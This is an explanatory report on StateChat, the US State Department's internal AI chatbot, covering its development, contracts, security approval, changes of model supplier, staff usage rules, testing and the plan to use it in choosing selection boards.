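# StateChat, the US State Department's internal AI chatbot

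## What is StateChat, and how was it built and released?

StateChat is a chatbot that the US State Department runs for its employees. The public cannot use it. It works much like ChatGPT. A user types a question or uploads a document, and a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, writes an answer. Staff may give it Sensitive But Unclassified (SBU) information, which the government must protect even though it is not classified, such as visa requests or embassy floor plans. The department opened the tool to its whole workforce in 2024, and by June 2026 more than 62,000 people had used it, MeriTalk reported.

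The Center for Analytics, the department's data and AI office, built StateChat and runs it. The department founded the center in 2019, and its help was in high demand well before the chatbot. Its head, Matthew Graviss, told a Senate committee in November 2023 that it had received over 350 requests for support in three years (Graviss, 2023, *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer (CDAO)*). The center was then part of the Office of Management Strategy and Solutions. It is now in the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology, the department's IT arm.

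Diplomats read and write a great deal. The department has about 80,000 staff and some 270 embassies and consulates, and in 2023 they produced an average of 6,300 cables a day, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. A cable is a formal written message between an embassy or consulate and Washington. Three of the department's big recurring reports, on subjects such as human trafficking and human rights, take more than 150,000 hours of work, Graviss said in Nextgov/FCW's *State’s AI chatbot journey started with collaboration* (2024).

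As public chatbots spread, staff began asking for one at work. Kelly Fletcher, the department's chief information officer, said in April 2024 that it was the request she heard most. In one of her examples, an employee could use a model to summarize a 30-page Russian document in English. Employees could already do that with public documents and public tools, but internal documents were a problem. "What I don't want is State Department data leaving the State Department environment," she said, as quoted in FedScoop's *State Department is launching an internal chatbot* (2024). She also expected that keeping the work on the department's own network would improve security.

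### The playbook and the projects before StateChat

The fullest account of how the State Department built StateChat is its own *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), a guide for other federal agencies that want to do something similar. The department had promised the guide to its funder, the Technology Modernization Fund, whose project page, *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*, lists an interagency playbook among the planned work. Fletcher and Amy Ritualo, by then the acting chief data and AI officer, signed the opening letter, and the department quietly released the guide in July 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI*.

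*State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) describes the playbook's seven phases. Groundwork takes two to three years, alpha and beta development take four to six months each, and the launch takes four to six weeks. The last three phases cover adoption, deeper functions and measuring impact. The playbook's early dates look tidied, and the team had some reason to tidy them because it was describing its own success to its own funder.

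Much of the finer detail about the first three phases also calls for caution, because it comes from a machine-readable version that ChatGPT compiled for StratML, a site that publishes agencies' plans in a standard format. Smith's article confirms the numbers of testers and the length of the beta, but the details of the first prototype and of the users' vote on features have no second source.

Before StateChat the center had run twelve projects that it calls campaigns, each six months long. In a campaign, future users, engineers and the officials who write policy work as one team. They try early versions on small groups and adjust the rules while they build, instead of settling every question of policy first. One campaign digitized and translated more than 115,000 documents and saved 76,500 hours, by the department's count. (The StratML version calls this project "AI for Reports Modernization"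 but also credits it with tracking $800 million in lease liability. That is an odd result for a project about reports, and ChatGPT may have merged two campaigns.)

StateChat seems to have grown out of a research aid. Graviss told Nextgov/FCW in September 2024 that the work had taken about a year and a half, which suggests it started in early 2023. He said it began as a research resource, before the team turned to generative AI and tried several models. In February 2023, the department launched an AI assistant for the officers who research and fact-check its human rights reports, Under Secretary Uzra Zeya said at an event covered by Federal News Network. That assistant was probably part of the same work, though neither official made the link.

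### The pilot, the money and the alpha test

In February 2024 the Center for Analytics asked for employee volunteers to test a chatbot and an automatic translation tool for two months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Dept. seeks employee volunteers to test AI chatbot* (2024). Volunteers signed up through a Google Form. They would use the tools for their existing work and give written and spoken feedback. The center also argued that building such software in-house would reduce costs and security risks.

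Three months later, the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), a federal fund that pays for agencies' technology projects, put $18.2 million into the department's generative AI work. The General Services Administration, which houses the fund, announced the award on May 16, 2024, in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments to enhance public services and efficiency* (2024). It was the fund's first investment in generative AI and one of its first two awards to the State Department, according to Federal News Network's *State, NOAA, Education win new IT modernization money*. Beyond the chatbot itself, the money paid for infrastructure, specialist hires, staff training and secure connections through which other software could reach the language models. More than 120 other projects later used the same platform.

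StateChat's alpha test, a small first trial meant to expose basic failures, involved about 150 people over several weeks. The testers included AI specialists, cybersecurity staff, people from the offices that set the rules for AI, and known heavy users of generative AI, so they were not typical employees. Such a group can test whether a system is secure and whether the login works in a distant embassy, but it is a poor guide to whether an ordinary consular officer would want to use the system.

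The prototype gave each tester a single chat thread, which the system deleted after 24 hours. Uploaded documents took hours to process. The prototype had no connection to the department's internal systems, so it could not look up a cable or an internal report. Testers saw at once that they needed to work with their own documents and that the chatbot needed access to the department's data. The team gave both higher priority.

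It also set up user support within weeks of starting, with an office hour, an in-tool feedback button, a weekly newsletter and a discussion group on Microsoft Teams. The alpha ended with a conditional authority to operate, a provisional security approval that let development continue.

### The beta test and "Thunderdome"

Security was the main worry in the alpha. In the beta, the wider trial that came next, the team wanted to know whether people would use StateChat at all. Over five months the number of users rose from about 150 to 8,000. Employees asked for access through an automated form and logged in with their department credentials. The team admitted them in waves, which gave it time to fix faults and write beginners' guides between waves. It repeated the line "StateChat is in beta, and it shows" to both users and leaders to keep expectations low.

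On June 28, 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told staff about a demonstration he had watched the day before, in which the chatbot turned around 30 cables that a departing officer might leave behind into a briefing for the successor. He said this took about five seconds, compared with days or even weeks by hand (Blinken, 2024, *A Conversation on Artificial Intelligence (AI) at State*). The demonstration was prepared, and Blinken was at the event to promote the technology. At the same event, Graviss said his team could analyze the tens of thousands of prompts employees had typed to learn how the heaviest users worked, then use the findings to train everyone else. MeriTalk reported that the trial also revealed security flaws, which the department fixed before the wider release.

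Requests for new features came in faster than the team could build them. To rank them it invented an exercise called Thunderdome, which runs in five steps:

1. The team gathers requests from every channel it has, including feedback forms, satisfaction surveys, office hours and its own observation of users. The point is to hear more than the loudest voices.
2. It sorts them into recurring themes and draws up possible features.
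3. A working session weighs each one for technical feasibility, likely impact and fit with the department's priorities.
4. Users vote on the shortened list.
5. The team publishes a roadmap, usually for the next six months.

The first Thunderdome drew on six feedback channels, about 800 survey answers and 22 interviews with heavy users. It produced a six-month roadmap built around the ten features that users had asked for most. Before users voted, the team removed ideas it thought infeasible or off course, so users only ranked the options that remained. The voters were volunteers, and the interviewees were the keenest among them. This is a sensible way to improve a product for people who already like it, but it gave much less say to employees who had tried StateChat once and given up, or had never asked for access.

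The department ended the beta based on readiness rather than a fixed date. It looked for a tool that held up under load, no open critical defects, steady use, good feedback, a support team that could handle more people, and backing from leadership. It then opened StateChat to all staff. *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Graviss, 2024), dated September 23, 2024, reports that the department had tested and was "maintaining" a generative AI model for SBU information. In the first quarter of live operation, the number of users rose from 12,000 to 23,000.

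### Conflicting dates and numbers

Sources disagree about how many people tested StateChat early on and when it launched. Fletcher has twice given numbers of testers that differ from those in her department's playbook, once in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* and once in a September 2025 talk covered by Global Government Forum's *US state department looking to agentic AI to ‘take action’ for officials* (2025). FedScoop has published one launch date in its news coverage and a different one on an awards page, *StateChat*.

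| Source | Early users | Opening to all staff |
|---|---|---|
| State Department playbook | About 150 in alpha, 8,000 after five months of beta | 2024 |
| Fletcher, in PYMNTS | 300, then roughly 3,000 | No date |
| Fletcher, in Global Government Forum | 3,000 beta testers | 2024 |
| FedScoop news coverage | 1,000 in April 2024 | August 2024 |
| FedScoop awards page | No number | Late 2024 |
| Nextgov/FCW | 10,000 by September 2024 | No date |

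Most of the user numbers are consistent with growth from 150 specialists to 1,000, 3,000 and then 8,000 users as waves of volunteers joined. Fletcher's figure of 300 is hard to reconcile with the 150 because she was describing the initial group. She may have been counting everyone who had access slightly later, but the record doesn't show whether she was.

August looks like the best date for the general launch. If the beta ended at 8,000 users, it was probably over by September, when Graviss reported 10,000. The department's later user survey also supports August, because it opened on August 26, 2025, after one year of full deployment, according to Smith. "Late 2024" is probably imprecise. The date is unclear partly because "launch" is ambiguous. Blinken spoke of "beta testing" at the June 2024 event, while Federal News Network, covering the same event, called the chatbot "recently released."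 In September, Nextgov/FCW described alpha testing as still under way, presumably of new features.

The playbook's order of events is harder to reconcile with the other sources. According to the playbook, the TMF money arrived in May 2024 and made the alpha test possible. Several weeks of alpha and five months of beta would then have lasted until about November, well after Graviss had his 10,000 users. The dates fit much better if the beta ended at the end of August. It would then have started around the beginning of April, the month of Fletcher's speech and FedScoop's figure of 1,000 users, and the pilot that recruited volunteers in February would have been the alpha.

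If that is right, the fund paid to expand StateChat, not to start it, since hundreds of employees, perhaps more, were already using the chatbot. The error may not be the department's own, because the claim that the money enabled the alpha appears in the version that ChatGPT compiled. Smith's article on the playbook gives the May date without linking the alpha to the fund.

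## What software and language models does StateChat run on?

The State Department runs StateChat on language models from commercial AI companies rather than training its own. It has changed supplier at least twice, from OpenAI to Anthropic and back. The chat window and the links to those models run on Palantir Foundry, a commercial data platform. The model receives department documents when a user uploads them or when StateChat draws on a connected collection, such as the archive of cables.

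### From the chat window to the model

Palantir helped develop StateChat's interface and worked on connecting the chatbot to language models, Nextgov/FCW reported in September 2024. When an employee asks a question, StateChat adds its own instructions before passing the question to a model. John Silson, director of analytics at the Center for Analytics, gave an example in FedScoop's *Mobile app, cable queries among planned expansions of State Department’s AI chatbot* (2025). StateChat might tell the model that it is a mid-career professional at the State Department and an expert in diplomacy, then specify a format for the answer. Without such context, a user may need a couple of attempts to get a right answer, and Silson worried that people would give up after one failure.

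Silson was describing changes to the text sent to the model, while the model itself stays the same. The department can therefore carry its instructions over to a new model, though it has to test them again because models respond differently to the same wording. The article calls this approach "fine-tuning", but in AI that term usually means extra training that alters the model.

The model runs in the cloud. Graviss's team tried several models before settling on Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers, so an organization's staff can use them without going to the public ChatGPT site. In mid-2025, Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job panels* (2025) still described StateChat as using technology from Palantir and Microsoft. Two more contractors worked on quality. Deloitte helped analyze prompts and answers, and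 Bright Star carried out independent audits.

A language model can't open the department's files by itself. When someone uploads a report, the software has to put its text, or the relevant parts, into the prompt. For a large collection, chatbots usually run a search first and give the model the best-matching passages. StateChat probably does the same. If so, a good answer about old cables depends on the search as much as on the model, because the model can't use a cable that the search missed.

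### The Palantir contract

The US State Department's *Brand Name Justification* explains why no brand other than Palantir would do, which federal agencies generally have to put in writing when they want a particular brand. It covers a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement that lets offices across the department order Palantir software and support. The department expected a single agreement to give it a clearer view of its IT spending and lower prices through volume.

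StateChat is only one of the listed uses of Foundry. The bureau that manages embassy buildings uses it to combine its data, the Operations Center uses it to follow crises, and the Bureau of Medical Services uses it to track supplies. The department wanted one product for all of these, so a company that offered only a chatbot would not have met its requirements. For instance, the platform had to be approved to handle secret data on classified networks, which StateChat doesn't need because it takes unclassified information.

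The department limited competition on the legal ground that only one source could supply what it needed. As support, it cited an August 2024 request for information to the industry, which drew 42 responses. It rejected 19 for not properly answering the request, 21 for failing mandatory requirements, and two more for failing other core technical requirements. Those rejections account for all 42 responses, yet the department then describes a closer review of "the remaining three" and concludes that only Palantir's product qualified. Either at least one of these numbers is wrong or some responses were counted twice, and it's impossible to tell how close any competitor came.

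The timing also favored Palantir. StateChat probably opened to all staff in August 2024, and Palantir was already working on it by then. A supplier in that position has an advantage because the customer tends to describe its needs in terms of the product it already uses. The justification relies heavily on Foundry's "Ontology", Palantir's name for its way of representing an organization's data as objects with properties and relationships. For example, an embassy building could be an object linked to its lease and its repair projects. This may well be useful, but other companies would find it hard to meet a requirement built around Palantir's own method.

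The department also argued that Foundry is "model agnostic", meaning that tools built on it can switch between language models from different vendors, and wrote that only Foundry could meet this requirement. That is hard to believe on its own, since Amazon's Bedrock and other cloud services also offer models from several companies. A more defensible claim is that no rival combined this with everything else on the list. The department also said that easy switching protects it against dependence on one supplier. Switching does reduce dependence on any single AI lab, but it leaves the department more dependent on Palantir, because the interface and the connections to internal data would be much harder to replace than the model.

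Foundry also includes a set of testing tools, the Evals Suite, which the department called critical for "high-fidelity, bias-free responses" from StateChat. Such tools can find errors and bias but can't guarantee that none remain. They are especially useful when a new model replaces an old one.

### The FISMA High approval

StateChat needed a full authority to operate, not just the conditional one that ended the alpha test, before it could use the department's sensitive data. The team aimed for FISMA High, the strictest of the three levels for unclassified systems, meant for those where a breach could do severe or catastrophic damage. Getting approval took about a year, according to the ChatGPT-compiled version of the State Department playbook.

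Part of the delay came from the number of offices involved. Several cybersecurity teams had to define the requirements and test the defenses. Other offices did a privacy assessment of the platform and settled questions that generative AI had raised for the first time, including how to keep records of text that AI helped write and how employees could experiment safely with real data.

Separately, independent evaluators tested StateChat before launch against seven characteristics, including security, privacy and reliability, and ten categories of risk chosen for diplomatic work.

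Gharun Lacy, who ran cyber and technology security at the Diplomatic Security Service, told Nextgov/FCW in 2024 that involving security staff early had sped up the work. His directorate was among the main early users, which made it quicker to report problems once they were found. A year is still a long time in this field, but the department would probably have needed longer if the security review had started only after the product was finished.

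The approval allowed StateChat to connect to cables, internal reports and content in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing files. It also covered several categories of sensitive but unclassified (SBU) information. According to the playbook, a lower approval would have limited the chatbot to material that was neither classified nor sensitive. Staff could have used it for a press release or a foreign news article, but not for most of what diplomats write and receive.

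That account may overstate the gap. Federal rules generally allow systems at the middle level, FISMA Moderate, to hold many kinds of sensitive unclassified information. The department may have needed High because of its own rules or because some of its data, such as embassy security details, would do unusual harm if leaked. The High approval did not allow StateChat to hold classified information, and separate, detailed rules cover what staff may enter.

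### Cables, phones and the staff rulebook

In March 2025 Silson described two features in development. One would let staff query the department's cables, for instance to find out when officials last met a particular person or what they had said around the world about a subject. The other was a mobile version for government phones, which diplomats could use between meetings.

StateChat now seems to have access to cables. The July 2026 playbook lists them among the sources that the High approval enabled it to use. It's less clear how far back the search goes or how it treats cables that only some employees may read. Those restrictions matter because the system has tens of thousands of users. According to the purchase justification, Foundry keeps each office's access restrictions in place as data moves around the platform, which is the kind of control a cable search would need. It's unclear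 whether the mobile version ever reached staff.

The department also has a search tool, FAM Search, for its roughly 25,000-page rulebook, the Foreign Affairs Manual (FAM). FAM Search uses the same backend as StateChat. It exposed outdated text in the manual, which is easy to miss when employees look up one rule at a time. An AI tool that accurately quotes an obsolete rule still gives the wrong answer, so someone has to correct outdated text in the manual and in any other collection the department connects to such a tool.

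### Projects that staff build themselves

The department designed the platform as a shared service from the start, so that other teams could use StateChat's security approval, contracts and model connections. More than 120 builder projects have done so, including crisis-management tools for urgent and life-threatening situations. Teams can get a sandbox (a closed environment where experiments can't disrupt working systems) and a secure connection to a language model. According to the playbook, quoted in MeriTalk (2026), these are also available to "citizen developers", employees who build software although it isn't their profession.

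With authorization, these experiments could use real department data from the start. This makes a trial far more informative, since a tool that works on tidy sample documents often fails on real ones, but it also makes mistakes more serious. The 120 projects are evidence of wide interest, but that total counts major applications and experiments together, and it doesn't measure how many are in regular use.

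All of this has to work in 190 countries, so the alpha test covered logins as well as answers.

### From OpenAI to Claude and back

By February 2026, StateChat was running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The date of the switch from OpenAI isn't public, but Anthropic released that model at the end of September 2025, so StateChat had used it for at most five months. Azure OpenAI carries only OpenAI's models, so the department must have reached Claude through another service.

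On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology." The State Department moved StateChat to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to an internal document described in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. Employees who had set up task-specific versions of the chatbot on Claude had until March 6 to move them to another approved model. A department spokesperson confirmed that Claude models were no longer available on its generative AI platform.

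This tested the claim that Foundry makes models easy to swap, and the claim seems to have held for StateChat as a whole. The change was probably more work for the owners of custom assistants, because instructions refined on one model can produce longer, vaguer or differently formatted answers on another. Only the person who uses the assistant is likely to notice.

The replacement was also older. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, about five months before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. According to the internal document, GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024. An anonymous source told Nextgov/FCW that the Claude version had data up to June 2025, 13 months later.

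### What the training cutoff affects

The cutoff does not affect work on documents that users supply, so a model with a cutoff of May 2024 can translate a letter from yesterday or summarize last week's cables. The cable briefing that Blinken saw demonstrated would work much the same with either cutoff. The change in cutoff did not make the department's stored files older either, although the report that the chatbot's "data" had gone back to May 2024 could give that impression.

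Answers can be out of date when they depend on information outside the supplied documents. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, and Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell that December. Claude's training data could have covered both events, but GPT-4.1's could not, so an employee who asked for background on Syria without attaching a document might have received a fluent answer that described Assad's government as still in power. The same gap can affect work on a supplied document. A model asked to check a draft may wrongly change a new minister's name to the old minister's, or misread a passing reference to an event that happened after its training data ends.

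Access to cables reduces the problem if the search finds recent and relevant ones, and the department can put key facts in the standing instructions, but neither measure solves it completely. Even with the later cutoff date, the training data tends to contain less about the last few months before the cutoff, because people had not yet written much about them. Diplomats often ask about recent changes, so it is safer for them to attach a current source whichever model is running.

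### The dispute over Anthropic

The president's order grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon argued that a private company should have no veto over military decisions, and later that Anthropic's public criticism meant it could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, calling the designation and the president's order unlawful retaliation.

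Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had punished the company for its speech, denied it due process and broken the law on supply chain risks. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than other "black box" AI models. Lin ruled for the government on a separation-of-powers claim and on some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

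The Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would appeal, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), and it is unclear whether it has since done so. It had appealed Lin's earlier order, which blocked the measures while the case continued. MLex (2026) reported that in April the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold to await a related case in Washington.

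The government won the Washington case on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate Pentagon designation made under a different law, finding that the secretary had stayed within his authority. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation concerns the Pentagon's purchases, so it does not appear to stop the State Department from buying Claude, though Lin's ruling doesn't require the department to do so.

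Other civilian agencies have kept using or buying Anthropic's tools. The Department of Energy's top IT official said that "everybody wants" Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). There is no public information on whether the State Department has brought Claude back or which model StateChat uses now. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* (2026) described the chatbot in October without naming a model. The last known model is GPT-4.1, reported in March. It was 20 months old by December 2026, and the department may well have replaced it without an announcement.

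## What may staff use StateChat for, and what rules apply?

Employees may use StateChat for a wide range of office work, as long as they keep classified information out of it and check what it produces. Officials mostly recommend it for drafting emails, summarizing, translating, brainstorming about policy and learning a new job. Many of the detailed rules are internal, so the public knows about them mainly from a 2024 compliance plan, the playbook and interviews with officials.

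### Everyday uses

Drafting email is the simplest use. An officer who has to turn down a meeting can paste the request into StateChat, give the reason and ask for a polite reply. She then needs to check the draft for offers of another date or promises to follow up, because language models often add such courtesies without being asked.

Embassies often need summaries and translations together. Local staff can spend entire days going through the news, picking out what matters to diplomats and translating it into English. With ChatGPT this takes seconds, according to CDO Magazine's *Don’t Put Anything into ChatGPT That You Wouldn’t Put into Google Search* (2025), an interview with Paula Osborn, the department's deputy chief data and AI officer. That doesn't include the time for someone who reads the language to check the text, which is still necessary because a fluent translation can turn an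 allegation into a fact and a summary can leave out an important article.

For policy work, an officer could describe a proposed fishing agreement and ask StateChat what the other government might object to. The risk is low, because colleagues who know the country can reject bad ideas. The department also wants to add more autonomous AI agents. Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, said in FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026) that these agents could stress-test a policy, but people would still make the foreign policy decisions.

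Staff can also ask about the department's own rules. Fletcher gave the example of an employee who needs to move a cat to Conakry, the capital of Guinea. The chatbot finds the relevant passages, and the employee can open the original text or ask for a summary, according to Government Executive's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* (2025). Staff can catch mistakes much more easily because the chatbot links to the original.

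### Taking over from someone who has already left

Diplomats move every two or three years, and a new arrival may find that the previous officer has already gone. The demonstration that Blinken described in June 2024 dealt with this problem: the chatbot turned about 30 cables into a briefing for the successor. For a new economic officer at an embassy, the work might go like this:

1. She collects her predecessor's cables, handover notes and meeting records, and leaves out everything classified.
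2. She uploads them and asks for the main contacts, promises from either side, open disputes and upcoming deadlines. She also asks for the number and date of the cable behind each point.
3. The software passes the text, or the parts that best match her request, to the language model, which writes a short briefing.
4. She compares the briefing with the cables, starting with the points she will have to act on.

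The last step takes the longest. These invented examples show the kinds of mistakes she is looking for:

| What the briefing tells her | What is in the cables |
|---|---|
| The trade ministry agreed to cut the tariff on medical equipment. | An official said the ministry would consider a cut. |
| The main contact is the deputy trade minister. | A later cable reports that the deputy minister has left office. |
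| There are no open disputes with US companies. | Nothing about disputes. The predecessor handled one by email. |

She can catch the first mistake by opening the cable and the second by comparing dates. The uploaded documents wouldn't reveal the third, so she has to ask colleagues, especially local staff who have worked at the embassy for years.

The model may also fill a gap with old information from its training, so a minister's name that is in the briefing but not in any of the cables is especially suspect.

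If she reads all 30 cables to check the briefing, she loses much of the benefit. A sensible compromise is to use the briefing to decide which cables to read first. Blinken's figure of about five seconds covered only the time to write the briefing.

### What staff may enter

Staff may enter SBU information into StateChat, but not classified information. The chatbot's security approval may not cover every category of SBU. Osborn said the department directs employees to its internal policy, which sets out the levels of sensitivity.

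Her rule of thumb for ChatGPT was to enter only what you would type into Google Search. That is good advice for the public site, but not for StateChat, which the department built so that staff could work with documents they would never put into a search engine.

Government-wide rules set a similar limit. A notice from ISOO (2026), the National Archives office that oversees the protection of classified and other controlled information, bars agency staff from entering such information into AI systems connected to environments without the required protection. Under US classification rules, a collection of unclassified facts can itself be classified if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. An officer who asks StateChat to combine dozens of cables may therefore need to consider the sensitivity of the answer as well as that of each cable.

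Osborn said the department also aimed to have a classified version running by the end of the fiscal year, in September 2025, but it's unclear whether that happened. In early 2026 Fletcher was still planning to bring classified networks into line with what MeriTalk called "more advanced unclassified capabilities," which suggests that the classified networks remained behind.

### Who answers for the output

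A person must review everything generative AI produces for the department, "regardless of audience or other circumstance," according to the compliance plan that Graviss prepared in September 2024. The reviewer must check that the text is accurate and appropriate.

In practice, employees are responsible for any StateChat text they use. Officials have advised staff to treat StateChat like an intern, whose work they would edit before it went to an ambassador. The comparison is useful but slightly overstates the chatbot's reliability, because a good intern can explain where a claim came from or admit to a guess, while a language model may invent a source and cite it in the same confident tone as a real one.

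The State Department's main AI rules are in 20 FAM 201, a chapter first released in 2023 in the "Data and Artificial Intelligence" volume of the *Foreign Affairs Manual*. The department's translation guidance, its rules of behavior for particular systems, and its January 2024 guidance on public AI tools repeat the review requirement. The January 2024 guidance also covers permitted uses, security, terms of service and records. The department describes its guidance on translation and public tools as internal. StateChat's rules of behavior don't appear to be public either, so outsiders can't tell whether they ban particular tasks, such as writing an employee's performance review.

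The Center for Analytics and the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology must approve any AI product, including other chatbots, and offices must first try what the department already provides. This gives the department more control over where its data goes, but an office with unusual needs may have to wait.

Some of these details may have changed since 2024. Graviss wrote his plan to comply with the Biden administration's AI rules, and the White House budget office has since set new rules for all agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The requirement for human review probably still applies, since officials still tell staff to question the chatbot's answers.

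### Records and privacy

A conversation with StateChat can be a federal record, which the department must keep for a set period. Under the law, information is broadly a record if it documents the government's business and is worth keeping as evidence of it. A long exchange in which an officer worked out the reasons for a policy might qualify, but a request to shorten an email probably doesn't need to be kept once the final email is on file.

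Fischer's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains to agencies how the definition of a record applies to inputs, outputs, audit trails and other AI materials. Agencies may destroy AI records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The alpha version of StateChat deleted each conversation after 24 hours, which would have been a problem if a tester had left the only copy of an important record in one.

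The State Department playbook mentions practices the department set up for managing AI-generated records, but the version compiled by ChatGPT gives no details. So it's unclear how long StateChat now keeps conversations, or whether employees must save important ones elsewhere.

Osborn said the department monitors both inputs and outputs, so employees shouldn't expect their conversations to be private from it. Graviss's team also planned to study tens of thousands of prompts to learn how people used the tool. Monitoring can help catch leaks and improve training. It could also discourage employees from asking basic questions or testing arguments against current policy, depending on who can read the prompts and whether names are attached.

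The rules also matter to people outside the department, because staff may enter their visa requests or other personal details. The department carried out a privacy impact assessment for its generative AI platform. Such assessments normally cover what personal information a system handles, why, and who can see it, but the compiled playbook doesn't include the findings. The department's general policy for personal information, *5 FAM 460 Privacy Policy* (2026), covers how employees collect, use, keep and share it.

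### Training

Nextgov/FCW reported in October 2026 that the department had trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years. The department has 80,000 staff, and more than 62,000 people had used StateChat by June. If the training and usage figures count each person once, at least 7,000 users had received no training.

It's unclear what an employee has to do to count as trained. The 2024 compliance plan describes an introductory course on AI and ChatGPT, a workshop on using AI at the department, and short videos for common tasks. The department also added AI to its mandatory annual courses on counterintelligence and insider threats. A workshop where people practice checking a summary should help much more than a few slides in a security course, but the total number of trained employees doesn't distinguish between the two.

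In September 2025, about a year after StateChat's general launch, Fletcher said that someone had asked her only a month earlier whether employees were allowed to use it. She said she had "wildly underestimated" how much training and conversation people would need. Nextgov/FCW reported that the playbook recommends fitting the training to people's skills and work instead of giving everyone the same course.

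The department also runs sessions at embassies. Use of the chatbot grows by "orders of magnitude" afterwards, Fletcher said in FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*. But more use doesn't show that people have become better at spotting mistakes, the skill the review rule depends on.

The department has sometimes released new features before writing the rules for them. In January 2026 Isabel Rioja-Scott, the director for AI workforce enablement, said the department had just launched custom assistants, which employees set up for one task, but still needed to write "rules of the road" for using these tools safely. Custom assistants make such rules more urgent because one employee's badly written instructions can produce the same mistake for everyone who uses the assistant.

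### Tests before release

The StateChat team ran three kinds of tests on each major prototype:

- **Functional tests** covered the software itself. The team put it under heavy load, tested its security controls, checked that people with disabilities could use it, and made sure that updates hadn't broken existing features.
- **AI performance tests** covered the answers. Testers looked at whether they were accurate in context and whether they contained misinformation, along with security, ease of use and reliability.
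- **User tests** put early versions in front of future users to see whether the tool helped with their real work.

A chatbot can pass one kind of test and fail another. It might log everyone in within seconds but give them wrong answers, or answer well but be too awkward to use. The team also required critical functions to work almost perfectly, but accepted some flaws in less risky ones so that it could release them sooner.

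Specialists outside the development team then carried out an independent evaluation. They judged StateChat on seven characteristics:

- safety
- security, including how well it recovers from attacks and faults
- whether people can explain and make sense of its answers
- protection of privacy
- fairness, without losing accuracy in context
- openness, with someone accountable for the system
- whether it works as intended, and does so consistently

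They also tested ten categories of risk specific to AI in diplomacy, which the compiled playbook doesn't name. The categories probably include made-up quotations from foreign officials or answers that contradict US policy, but that is a guess.

The department's wording of this list comes almost entirely from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The exception is fairness, which the department describes as "contextual accuracy maintained" and the institute as "with harmful bias managed." Either the department changed the phrase or ChatGPT did when it compiled the text. The difference matters because an answer can be accurate in context and still treat groups unfairly, for instance if the chatbot summarizes one group's complaints less fully than another's.

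The department set up its own independent testing team, so at least some of the evaluators were separate from the developers but worked for the same employer. That is better than having developers evaluate their own work, but it isn't the same as an outside review with published findings.

The department doesn't appear to have published any results, such as error rates or a list of failed tests. The evaluation took place before launch, and it's unclear whether the evaluators repeated it each time StateChat changed models.

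### Choosing the Foreign Service Selection Boards

On June 9, 2025, the department announced in a cable that StateChat would help choose the members of the Foreign Service Selection Boards, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI*. This use is much more sensitive than drafting or summarizing, because the boards, which meet every year, play a critical role in deciding which diplomats are promoted.

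According to the cable, StateChat would "perform unbiased selection" using employees' grades and their skill codes, which identify their specialties. The department would then screen the resulting list for disciplinary and security problems before creating the panels. It had abruptly postponed the boards the month before and told the members it had already chosen that they were no longer needed.

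A spokesperson said that the evaluations themselves "will not be done by AI." That left open whether a chatbot should choose the evaluators, whose experience and judgment can affect who gets promoted.

The Foreign Service Act of 1980 requires the boards to include "a substantial number of women and members of minority groups." It also requires public members, who come from outside the government. Reuters reported that the cable did not mention female or minority representation. A selection based only on grades and skill codes could meet the requirement for women and minorities only by chance, so someone would have to check the result and perhaps change it. The Trump administration has repeatedly attacked diversity programs, which makes the omission seem less likely to be an oversight.

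A chatbot is also an odd tool for this job. If the aim was a neutral draw from a list of eligible officers, a short conventional program could make a random selection that anyone could repeat and check. Even when a language model is asked to choose randomly, the order of the names or the wording of the request can affect its choice. StateChat may have passed the selection to ordinary software on the same platform, which would reduce this problem, but Reuters' account of the cable doesn't explain the method.

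Reuters quoted no objection from diplomats or their union, and it's unclear whether the department went ahead and chose the boards this way.

### Agents that act for staff

The department's next goal is for AI to take actions as well as answer questions. In September 2025, for example, Fletcher said she wanted the chatbot to tell an employee how much leave they had and then "put in my leave slip, which is in a different system." She added, "We're building to that."

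To request leave for an employee, an agent would have to read the leave balance in one system, enter the right dates in another and submit the request under the employee's name. An employee can ignore a wrong balance from a chatbot, but an agent may already have sent a wrong request to a supervisor. Because a person must review all AI output, agents would have to stop for approval before acting unless the department changed the rule for routine tasks.

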